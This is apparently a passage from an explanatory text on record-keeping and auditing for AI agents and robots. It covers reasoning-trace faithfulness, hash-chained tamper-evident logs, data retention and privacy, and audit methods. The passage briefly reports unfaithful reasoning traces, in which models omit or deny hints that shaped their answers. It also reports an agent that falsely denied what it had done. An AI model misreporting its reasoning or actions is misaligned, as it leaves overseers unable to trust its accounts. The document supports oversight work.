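Most of this is ordinary engineering, except for recording how retrieved information influenced a decision. As with a provenance graph, software can record that the agent read the transport policy at 14:21, but not how the policy affected the decision. The usual source for that is what the model wrote while it was deciding.

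### Does a reasoning trace show why the agent acted?

A *reasoning trace* is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. Suppose the agent wrote at 14:28, "No reply yet. Two smaller bookings would each stay below £200 and still make the deadline." This looks like the explanation the hospital wants. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and they have tested faithfulness in two main ways.

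One method is to ask a question with and without a hint that suggests a particular answer, find the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes early experiments of this kind in which hints substantially shifted models' answers but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Later work on models trained to reason at length found cases in which the model wrote that it saw no hint in the question although the hint had demonstrably affected its answer, so an investigator who relied on the trace would wrongly rule out the hint as the cause.

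The other method changes the trace itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, that half probably had little effect on the answer. The experiments suggested that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A high faithfulness score on examination questions is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully an agent explains van bookings.

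*Lie to Me* also reports that three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. The study behind this finding used only one set of multiple-choice questions and one type of hint, in which the user appears to favour an answer.

Percentages in this field also need careful reading because they depend on how each study decides whether a trace "mentions" a hint. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Young that classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's preferred answer, agreement between two of the classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two studies could easily rank similar models in opposite orders because they graded the traces differently.

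Traces still seem worth keeping, because what they include is better evidence than what they omit. If the agent wrote about staying below £200 before it split the booking, the hospital has good reason to suspect that the limit mattered. If the trace contains only remarks about traffic, the hospital has learned much less, since models can leave out factors that influenced them. A trace can also suggest what to test. The hospital could rerun the 14:28 decision fifty times with a 15:00 deadline and fifty times with an 18:00 deadline. If the agent splits the booking in 40 of the first fifty runs and 2 of the others, the deadline drove the choice, whatever the trace contains.

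Moving the deadline in smaller steps would show roughly how much delay the agent accepts before it stops waiting for approval. This estimate is about the closest the hospital can get to the robot's time weight, and it would hold only for this model, this prompt and very similar requests.

The hospital should store a trace written before the action separately from the agent's later accounts. The words written at 14:28 could have affected the booking at 14:30, because the model generated its next steps from text that included them. If the duty manager asks at 17:00 why there were two vans, the agent composes a new answer from the text available to it at that time. It might reply that two vans reduced the risk of a breakdown, which is plausible but may have played no part in the booking. Later accounts can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied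 what it had done. The hospital should record the later answer as a statement made at 17:00, and an investigator should check it against the tool calls.

An agent's trace is difficult to replace if nobody saved it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved snapshots of an agent's state are generally not enough to reconstruct its reasoning faithfully. Replay could produce the same text again only with the same model, every input and repeatable settings.

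### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the final text, as when someone pastes a report by several agents into an email and the record of which agent wrote which part stays on a server or is lost. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose putting that information into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that depends on the preceding tokens. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against every key and looks for where the best match changes from one agent to another. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, this marking did not significantly change the models' accuracy.

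With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The auditor had only the final text, with no logs or names. A method that compared the text with a typical profile of each agent, without using marks, assigned 72.9% to 76.6% of tokens correctly. The marks added between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the team.

The same paper reports a much lower range, 21.5% to 24.5%, for a different task on different data. A language model read the transcript of a failed job and had to name the agent responsible for the failure. With the agents' names in the transcript, it was right 33% to 54% of the time, depending on the procedure. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4.2%. Using the marks to restore the names raised it to 21.5% to 24.5%, roughly half the accuracy with the original names. This range is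 far below the method's accuracy of over 80% because finding who caused a failure is much harder than finding who wrote a passage, not because the names were removed. The marks helped less in finding the step where the job went wrong, which the model identified in 4% to 15% of cases with them and 3% to 10% without.

Nian and colleagues assume that every agent cooperates by adding its marks. They did not test attempts to forge or suppress the marks, which heavy rewriting gradually destroys. The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which an organisation that rents a model may not have.

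Agents that act rather than write pose a more basic problem. *TRACE* (2026) points out that software converts their decisions into structured records of tool calls, which loses most of the marked text. A van booking, for example, consists of two addresses, a time and a price, with hardly any wording to carry a mark. Some researchers therefore put the mark in the agent's choice of actions, but often only one tool will do the job, and nudging the agent towards another would make it fail. Even perfect marks on the agents' messages would establish only which agent wrote the instruction to use two vans, not whether the duty manager ever saw the request for approval.

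## Keeping records intact, affordable and private

If a technician edited change record C-118 to show a time weight of 1 instead of 2, the hospital robot's collision at 14:03 would look like a planner fault rather than a result of urgent mode. An organisation can rarely prevent such an edit, because somebody has to administer the database, but it can make the log *tamper-evident*, so that a later reader can detect the change.

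### Hash chains

The usual method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash, the short code computed from its contents, also covers the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes the chain in Oathpost, a program that checks AI agents' tool calls before they run. Its formula is essentially:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, written in a fixed format so that the same contents always give the same hash. The symbol $\|$ means joining data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, $h_0$.

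A simplified version multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 10. The last column shows the codes after someone changes the time weight in C-118 from 2 to 1.

| Entry | Number in it | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-118 | Time weight, 2 | 70 + 2 = 72 | 70 + 1 = 71 |
| 14:03 trip | Cost of route A, 16 | 504 + 16 = 520, so 20 | 497 + 16 = 513, so 13 |
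| Second trip | Cost of route A, 16 | 140 + 16 = 156, so 56 | 91 + 16 = 107, so 07 |

If the technician changes only the weight, an auditor who recalculates the first code gets 71, but the log still contains 72. If the technician replaces 72 with 71, the second entry stops matching. To hide the edit, the technician has to recalculate every later code, and the chain then ends in 07 instead of 56.

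It is easy to find a different entry with the same toy code, since a weight of 102 would also give 72. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share a value.

### Merkle trees, signatures and outside witnesses

An auditor checking an old entry against the newest hash in a chain has to work through everything in between. A *Merkle tree* reduces the number of steps. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. In a tree of four entries, an auditor who knows the root can check the third entry using only the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two.

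Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for one entry in a log of a million contains at most 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while a list of all the hashes would take up 32 MB. The hospital could therefore give the visitor the record of the 14:03 trip, with proof that it belongs to the log, and keep every other trip confidential.

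A *digital signature* shows whose key was used to sign a record. The signer uses a private key to produce a code that anyone with the matching public key can check. Oathpost periodically signs the root of a Merkle tree covering a range of entries.

Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even signed logs can be rewritten if a hospital holds the only copy and the only signing key, because it can change the whole history and sign it again. Ojewale and colleagues suggest separate signatures for each writer or organisation. This would stop the hospital from forging entries by the robot's supplier, but the hospital could still forge its own.

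Someone outside the hospital has to hold an earlier hash to expose a complete rewrite. If the hospital's insurer received the hash 56 after the second trip, it could tell that a chain later giving 07 at that point had been changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, lets operators deposit the latest hash in locked cloud storage or a *transparency log*, an append-only log open to outside checks. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. The outside party receives only a hash, so it doesn't have to handle patients' data. It does have to be independent, because a storage account that the hospital's administrators can unlock would add little protection.

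The protection also starts only at deposit, so with hourly deposits an administrator has up to an hour to alter or remove new entries. In Shaw's exported logs, up to several hundred events at a time were not yet covered by a signed root.

### What a valid chain can miss

If someone deletes the newest entries from a chained log, the shorter chain that remains is still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this from a test of its own log. The checker detected changes to an entry's model, time or tool, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

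An ordinary crash can do the same damage. Shaw set a database to confirm each entry before it was safely on disk, then killed the database during five runs. Every run lost at least one decision after the agents' software had received it, seven in total, but all five chains still passed verification. If one of those decisions had permitted a refund, the money would have gone out with no record of who authorised it.

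A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If an agent books a van through a website instead of the checked booking tool, there is no entry to verify. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, either. If the robot's position sensor fails and the software records route C while the robot drives down route A, the chain will preserve the mistake.

*Sequence numbers* help reveal missing entries. If entry 118 is followed by entry 120, a reader knows that entry 119 is missing. A loss at the end of the log is detectable only if somebody else knows the latest number. For example, the ward could receive the entry number with each delivery, so it would still have the number if someone removed the entry.

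To detect false and missing entries, the hospital needs separate recorders that do not share the same fault. Door sensors could show that the robot took route A when its log records route C. The blood bank's own log could reveal a trip that the robot never recorded. Such recorders add little if one supplier runs them all and can edit all their records.

Shaw used a cross-check of this kind to test Oathpost's normal setting, which saves each decision safely before giving the answer. The client software kept its own list of requests and answers, and a separate program compared that list with the chain. Across 70 runs, most with a deliberate fault such as a full disk or a lost network connection, the clients sent 155,946 requests. The program found no answer missing from the chain, no request recorded twice and no record without a request. However, Shaw did only five runs for each type of fault,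 and five runs without a loss are compatible with losses in as many as 45% of such incidents.

The cross-check also found 287 decisions that the chain contained but the client never received, and 4,548 that arrived after the client would normally have stopped waiting. A recorded permission therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, so auditors also need a record of the outcome.

### A chain for the model's whole life

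The robot's decision record includes the version of its planner, but the hospital may also need to know who tested and approved that version. Ojewale and colleagues propose a hash-chained trail for language models that covers pretraining, the choice of a base model, adaptation, deployment and monitoring. Software automatically logs events such as the start of fine-tuning or the completion of a deployment. People add entries for approvals, declarations of compliance and *waivers*, which permit exceptions to normal controls. Each human entry includes the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

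Every entry uses shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so investigators could filter the trail by deployment. In the scenario where a bank's chat assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage, they could see which evaluation preceded the approval and whether anyone changed the instructions afterwards. An industry could also add its own rules to the format, such as requiring an approval before any deployment, and use software to check that they were followed.

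The researchers built a small open-source version in Python. It attaches to a common training program with a few lines of code, and a separate command lets a risk manager add an approval to the same log file. The verifier recalculates the hash chain and reports the first mismatch. It would miss entries cut from the end unless an outsider held the latest hash, although the paper states that the check confirms nobody has truncated the log.

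Suppliers may not want to share their full logs, partly to protect trade secrets. Under this design, a supplier can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless fields such as the model's version and the hash of its file. Without seeing the training data, the hospital could then confirm that it had installed the approved file.

Nian and colleagues point out that this trail records a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's actions, so it has no entry types for tool calls, retries or hand-offs. An investigator would need both this trail and a log of the agent's actions, linked by the model's version. Even then, the order of events doesn't establish that one caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge.

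### The delay that each record adds

Nian and colleagues report timings for Aegis, a program that intercepts agents' tool calls, checks them against policy and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls below 14.7 milliseconds and 99% below 23.1. They present this as the delay from checking a call with tamper-evident records. But the steps they list are extracting the call's text, a network round trip, classification and policy evaluation. They don't mention writing the record, so the full delay could be longer.

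Cryptography accounts for little of the delay, and storage takes longer. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, mostly to verify signatures. In Shaw's tests, also on a laptop, adding one entry to the chain took a median of 15.6 milliseconds, and a complete decision took 32 milliseconds when nothing was wrong. Either delay is trivial for a language model that takes seconds to answer, or for a robot that chooses a route every few minutes. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second has only 10 milliseconds for each, so it could not wait for such a record.

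A chain also creates a queue, since the software can't finish an entry until it has the hash of the previous one. Oathpost gives each customer a separate chain, and one customer could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became long. At full load, four customers together made about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. A hospital with many robots could likewise give each robot its own chain and connect the chains with references such as "weights from C-118".

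Skipping the wait for the disk saves little time. With a single writer, it raised the rate from 56 entries a second to 70, and that setting lost seven decisions. Writing entries in batches can save much more. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled about 242 requests a second when it saved each record to disk separately and 27,193 when it collected them in memory first. However, a crash can lose any records still in memory.

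The designers must also decide what the system does when it cannot write a record. Oathpost can refuse the action, or let it proceed and note on the client's disk that the action ran without a recorded decision. Refusing seems right for an agent that issues refunds. For a robot carrying urgently needed blood, stopping because a log server has failed could do more harm than a gap in the log. This setting trades evidence against speed, just as urgent mode trades safety against speed, so the hospital needs to record changes to it too.

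### How much history to keep

A robot that makes 200 trips a month will never fill a disk with decision records, but a system that decides several times a second may, and searching its history can take too long. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2021), in *Event-driven temporal models for explanations*, measured storage use and search time with a tool called ETeMoX. They applied it to the simulated airborne base stations that move to keep phone users connected, using three learning methods.

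Each full history contained 40,000 states. The researchers kept only every 10th, 100th or 500th step and calculated the average number of connected users in each of ten training episodes. They used a statistical test to compare these averages with those from the full history, and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a significant difference.

| States kept | Number | Storage | Time to calculate averages | p-value |
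|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40,000 | 126–162 MB | 42–43 s | – |
| Every 10th | 4,000 | 15–24 MB | 4.6–4.8 s | 0.88–0.95 |
| Every 100th | 400 | 1.7–1.9 MB | 0.34–0.38 s | 0.37–0.62 |
| Every 500th | 80 | 0.46–0.95 MB | 0.08–0.09 s | 0.0001–0.005 |

Keeping every 10th state cut storage by at least 85% and was still enough to identify the best episode for each learning method. Keeping every 100th state also gave averages that did not differ significantly from those of the full record, but with only ten episodes to compare, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Keeping every 500th state left eight snapshots per episode, and the averages were clearly inaccurate.

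At 3 to 4 kilobytes per state, a system that makes ten decisions a second would produce about 3 GB a day. Keeping a tenth of that would save storage and be enough to estimate averages, but people want more than averages from these records.

Investigators usually want records of particular decisions, and sampling often misses rare ones. If the hospital logged one trip in ten at random, there would be a 90% chance that it had no record of the 14:03 collision. Even if a type of incident happened five times a year, there would be a 59% chance that the log contained none of that year's cases.

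Sampling can also destroy patterns that extend over several steps. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues searched the full histories for handovers, in which a user connected to one station had, three steps later, a better connection to the other. They found 590 with one learning method, 1,784 with another and 82,176 with the third, out of 42 million combinations of user, station and time. (The paper labels the resulting fractions as percentages, which understates the handover rate a hundredfold.) The high count helped explain why the third method performed worst. They could not have found any handovers this way in a log of every 10th step, because no two steps in it would be three apart.

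### Logging when something happens

*Event-triggered logging* records a decision when it meets a preset condition. ETeMoX can filter incoming data for such conditions before storing it. In one test, it kept only the steps at which the software tried an action other than the one it rated highest. These were the same steps that a search of the full history found. With one learning method, it kept 562 of the 40,000 states, which reduced storage from 126 MB to 8.8 MB. The other two methods tried such actions more often, and their filtered histories took up 18 MB and 21 MB.

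For the hospital robot, useful triggers would include a collision, a human override, a constraint that excluded the route that would otherwise have scored best, and a narrow gap between the best two options. The robot should log every change of weights even when no trigger occurs, because these changes are few and the decision records depend on them.

A log selected this way gives a distorted picture of ordinary behaviour. When Parra-Ullauri and colleagues calculated average user numbers from the exploratory steps alone, the results were less reliable. The hospital can avoid this by also keeping a random sample of ordinary trips and recording the sampling rate. Suppose 20 of its 200 monthly trips involve a collision, and it keeps all of those and a tenth of the rest. The log will contain about 38 trips, more than half of them with collisions. Counting each ordinary trip ten times gives the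 true collision rate of 10%.

Triggers also fail for events that nobody anticipated or that the software doesn't detect. A robot that brushes against a visitor without detecting the contact will treat the trip as ordinary. One remedy is to keep everything for a few weeks, long enough for most complaints to arrive, and then thin the log. The law may require some records to be kept longer.

### Privacy and erasure

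Keeping everything for longer is also worse for the people in the records. C-118 contains a nurse's staff number, and Ward 4's request for blood might name a patient. A year of logs would show which nurses used urgent mode most often, and managers could use this information to monitor them. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users.

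*Data minimisation* means collecting only the personal data that a purpose requires. To check that the nurse in charge switched on urgent mode, an auditor needs the nurse's identity and role, but not the patient's name or diagnosis. Ojewale and colleagues favour logging data about an interaction rather than its full text. The main log would hold hashes or redacted summaries, with a pointer to a fuller record under tighter control.

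This works well for the robot, whose decision depends on minutes and collisions. It works less well for the hospital's booking agent, because the exact wording of a request or instruction may be the only evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Keeping the full text in a separate store for a limited time is probably the best compromise.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which is a problem when someone is entitled to have their data erased. The solution is to encrypt the personal details, store them outside the part the chain covers, and include only a hash of them in the entry. Deleting the key then makes the details unreadable, including in old backups, while the chain remains valid. *aiAuthZ* uses a version of this. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted details from each row but keeps the row, and adds an entry recording the deletion.

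A hash of personal data can reveal the data if there are few possible values. Anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit staff numbers in a moment and see which one matches. The software should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the key.

Erasing the ward's request also prevents investigators from replaying any decision that depended on its wording. If the ward has kept its own copy and the random value, however, investigators can still use the hash in the log to confirm that the copy is genuine.

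*Access by role* limits who can read the remaining data. The visitor might receive the record of one trip without the staff number, and the operator might see weights and route costs but no names. An investigator could see names for the hour around the collision. Ojewale and colleagues would also log each export to record who inspected which evidence.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

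In 2025, the conflict between preserving evidence and deleting data arose over ChatGPT's very large conversation logs. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other publishers joined. The plaintiffs wanted the logs as evidence of how ChatGPT used their work, but OpenAI was deleting some conversations, in part because users had asked it to.

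On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*) applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it, although people who deleted a conversation that summer could reasonably have thought it was gone. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' overview, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

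The parties then sought a narrower arrangement. In August the judge approved a plan to sample the chats marked for deletion, as MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reports. In October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months.

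OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to web domains that the plaintiffs had identified. The order did not change OpenAI's obligations under the federal court rule on lost electronic evidence.

The dispute moved from keeping logs to handing them over. On 7 November the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversation logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she declined to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when those details were removed and a protective order was in place. *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) reports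 that a January ruling upheld the order. These safeguards reduce the risk considerably, but what people type into a chat can still reveal who they are after their names are removed.

In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, so that nobody could search them (News Plaintiffs, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

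Deletable keys would not have avoided this conflict, because an order to preserve data also forbids destroying the keys to it. A company can keep data out of such an order only by never collecting it. But the log's design can limit how much an order has to cover. If the hospital encrypts each trip's personal details under a separate key, it can suspend deletion for the 14:03 trip alone and keep deleting the rest. The suspension should have its own change record, with the court order, the trips it covers and the date deletion may resume.

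## How an auditor uses the records

Suppose an inspector audits the hospital robot's use of urgent mode in April and May, when it made 200 trips a month. On 1 May the transport committee extended urgent mode from blood deliveries to all medicines (change record C-96). The 14:03 collision happened later that month.

### From the rule to the single case

The inspector first states the rule to test, which is that no time weight may exceed 1.5 without a named approver. C-118 names both the committee that approved urgent mode and the nurse who switched it on, so before anyone opens the log, the inspector has to decide whose approval counts and whether it still counts after the mode should have expired. The inspector should also choose any statistical thresholds at this stage, because twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce about one false alarm.

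The inspector next checks that the record is complete and intact. An earlier hash held by the hospital's insurer would expose a rewritten chain, but not trips that the robot never logged. To find those, the inspector compares the log with the wards' receipts. The receipts show 404 deliveries, while the log has only 400 decision records. The four missing trips may be harmless, but they could also be trips with collisions.

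The auditor also needs to see earlier versions of any edited entry. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. An auditor who saw only the current values would have found nothing wrong.

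If the log is trustworthy, the inspector can reconstruct individual cases. Good candidates are trips that led to complaints, trips on which two routes nearly tied, and a few chosen at random. For each one, the inspector follows the links from the decision record to the change record, replays the choice, and asks the staff what they did. Cobbe and colleagues warn against relying on written procedures, because daily practice often departs from them.

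Reviewing individual cases is a poor way to find rare breaches. Nurses switched on urgent mode 60 times in the two months. If three of those changes had no approver, a random sample of ten changes would miss all three 57% of the time.

### Testing every decision

Software can check all 400 decision records for decisions outside the approved weights. It matches each trip to the change record in force and compares the weights, times and scope. Suppose 120 trips used a time weight of 2, and six of them began after a nurse's approval of urgent mode had expired.

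The software should also recalculate which route the planner would have selected using the approved weights. If the robot took route A instead of route B on a trip logged with a weight of 1 and the usual route figures, either the planner used a different weight or the logged figures are wrong.

To look for shifts after a change record, the inspector compares outcomes before and after C-96.

| | April | May |
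|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips, all on route B | 170 | 110 |
| Collisions on ordinary trips | 17 | 11 |
| Urgent trips, all on route A | 30 | 90 |
| Collisions on urgent trips | 14 | 41 |
| All collisions | 31 | 52 |
| Private areas crossed on route A | 60 | 180 |
| Private areas crossed on route B | 170 | 110 |

Collisions rose by two-thirds. If collisions happen independently and the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Ordinary trips averaged 0.1 collisions in both months, and urgent trips averaged 0.47 in April and 0.46 in May, so the corridors had not become more dangerous. The rise appears to have come from the robot making more urgent trips, as C-96 allowed.

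The last two rows show which patients lost privacy. The number of private areas crossed rose by about a quarter overall, from 230 to 290, but it tripled for patients along route A and fell by 35% for those along route B. A hospital-wide average would hide this difference. It would also hide that the benefit, about 180 minutes saved over 60 extra urgent trips, went to the wards waiting for medicines.

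The decision record contains only the number of private areas, so the inspector needs a map to work out which rooms they were. To find out whether older patients were worse affected, the inspector would also need to know who was in those rooms, and the hospital may have deleted that information to protect privacy. Deleted data caused a similar problem in a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2020. According to Chappidi and colleagues, a British police force's face recognition system deleted images of people it did not recognise, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. To compare error rates between groups, an assessor needs to know how many people from each group the cameras scanned, including those who did not match anyone on the watchlist.

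### Responsibility and the report

To assign responsibility for the 14:03 collision, the inspector follows the chain from the planner to C-118, then to the nurse and the committee. Nobody in the chain broke a rule. The nurse had authority to switch on urgent mode, the planner chose the route with the lowest cost, and a collision was always fairly likely on route A. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters to argue that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, and that they may have no single root cause. The inspector's most useful finding may therefore be that the committee doubled the time weight without adding the cap on expected collisions that would have kept the robot on route B.

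Finding the cause is harder when the system is an AI agent that takes many steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines levels of record by what an auditor can do with the record alone. At level 1, the auditor can recover the steps behind a decision in order, which most monitoring tools already allow. At level 2, the auditor can change the action at one step and rerun the sequence while keeping the original random draws everywhere else. The question of which component caused the outcome has no answer below level 2.

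For each rule, the auditor should report that the hospital complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. The report should also mention the four missing trips, because readers need to know about them to judge the verdicts. It can recommend remedies as well. Cranefield and Oren list four from research on public services: correcting the error, sanctions, compensation, and measures to prevent a repeat. The hospital might compensate the visitor, and a cap on collisions would protect future visitors. Cobbe and colleagues would have the hospital also keep a record of the audit, including the findings, what the hospital did about them, and who had access to the data.

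### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, sets out five conditions that an agent's log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each condition has two main metrics.

| Condition | Metrics | A failure in the robot's log |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are recoverable | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields kept for each logged action | The trip appears, but not its route |
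| The whole process is covered | Share of phases observed; total time or number of steps missing | The log omits a plan that a nurse cancelled |
| Rules are checkable | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay before a violation can be detected | The log has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility is attributable | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered | The chain stops at a shared login |
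| Evidence is intact | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify the log | Any technician can edit an entry |

The metrics come in pairs because one alone can mislead. A log that lists every trip but gives only its start time would score 100% for actions recorded and close to zero for fields kept. A log that covers nine of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

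A system counts as auditable if it meets a chosen threshold on seven of the ten metrics. The other three (the delay before detection, the average chain length and the verification time) describe how good an audit would be or how many resources it would take. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so a hospital could declare its robot auditable by setting them low. They also haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system using all five conditions.

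Their evidence that current agents fall short is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, though only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. They argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a tool that accepts unchecked input might still keep an excellent log.

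### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues also prove that more logging cannot make up for a missing field. Let $\pi$ be a rule, $\mathcal{L}$ the log and $F_\pi$ the set of fields needed to check the rule. $S_\pi$ is the set of steps that could supply evidence, which must contain at least one step, and $\hat{F}(s;\mathcal{L})$ is the set of fields that an auditor can recover about step $s$. The symbol $\bot$ means undecidable. The proposition is:

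$$\exists f \in F_\pi \text{ such that } f \notin \hat{F}(s;\mathcal{L}) \text{ for all } s \in S_\pi \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

An auditor can check the rule only if the relevant steps together contain every necessary field. If a field is missing from every step, it is also missing from the combined record.

To check the hospital's rule, an auditor needs two fields from the change record, the time weight and the approver. Without the approver field, the 60 changes to a weight of 2 would look the same whether a nurse had approved all of them or none. A staff rota would show who was in charge at 14:02, but not who switched on urgent mode. Adding the field later would not show who had approved the earlier changes.

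Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong, because its proof assumes that a rule always needs all of its fields. If the time weight had never risen above 1.5, the robot would have complied no matter who the approvers were, so the missing field matters only for changes above the limit.

The hospital could avoid the problem by rewording the rule to require an approver's name in the log for every weight above 1.5. A blank would then itself be a violation, which gives staff a reason to fill it in. However, the inspector would be testing whether staff kept records, and a name in the log is weaker evidence of approval than a signature.

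The result applies only to rules that software can check against log fields. Checking whether nurses used urgent mode only in real emergencies requires judgement, however complete the log is.

### Traceability and reviewability

All of these tests take the hospital's rule as given. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll wants the record to go further back. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) says that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. Kroll compared AI principles and policy documents from around the world and identified what they require of software and where the available tools fall short. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) lists transparent design and reproducibility among Kroll's conditions for traceability, and structured logs among the tools.

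The inspector can also test whether urgent mode served its purpose. If the committee extended it so that patients would not wait for medicines, but nurses used it to send routine refills to a store cupboard, every trip might have an approver and still defeat that purpose. Kroll and colleagues point out that software developers usually record decisions about changing goals in improvised notes, if at all, except for heavily regulated products such as medical devices and flight controls.

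Cobbe and colleagues' principle of *reviewability* extends the record to the organisation around the system. They divide automated decision-making into four stages with twelve steps:

- **Commissioning:** procurement, problem definition and impact assessment
- **Model building:** data collection, pre-processing, training and testing
- **Decision-making:** deployment, use and consequences
- **Investigation:** audit and disclosure

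The robot's change records and decision records mostly belong to the decision-making stage. For the commissioning stage, the hospital would add the supplier's contract, its own risk assessment and the minutes of the meeting that extended urgent mode.

The English administrative law that inspired this approach requires a decision-maker to consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. The inspector could apply the same test without understanding how the planner works, by checking the minutes to see whether the committee looked at route A's collision figures before it approved C-96.

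Cobbe and colleagues ask whether a record is relevant to the people who will receive the account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They don't want organisations to record everything. They also acknowledge that reviewable systems may not capture interactions with other systems. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording how data moves between systems and organisations to fill this gap. For example, if the blood bank's software marked every request as urgent, the cause of the extra trips would not be in the hospital's own log.

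### Why good records may change nothing

Organisations keep logs mainly for their own use. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 31% said they did so to comply with the law. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found a similar imbalance in 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Of these documents, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an agent's action. Research papers seldom describe complaints procedures, so this is weak evidence about what companies offer.

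Records made for developers can be adapted to help other people. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. The hospital could fit this on one page for the visitor, provided its developers logged the approver.

Another difficulty is that the audited organisation usually designs the log. Outsiders were mainly responsible for defining records in only 16% of the surveyed organisations. Almost a quarter of respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some may have had good reason, since 47% said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and mostly had no more than five years' experience,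 so the percentages are rough.

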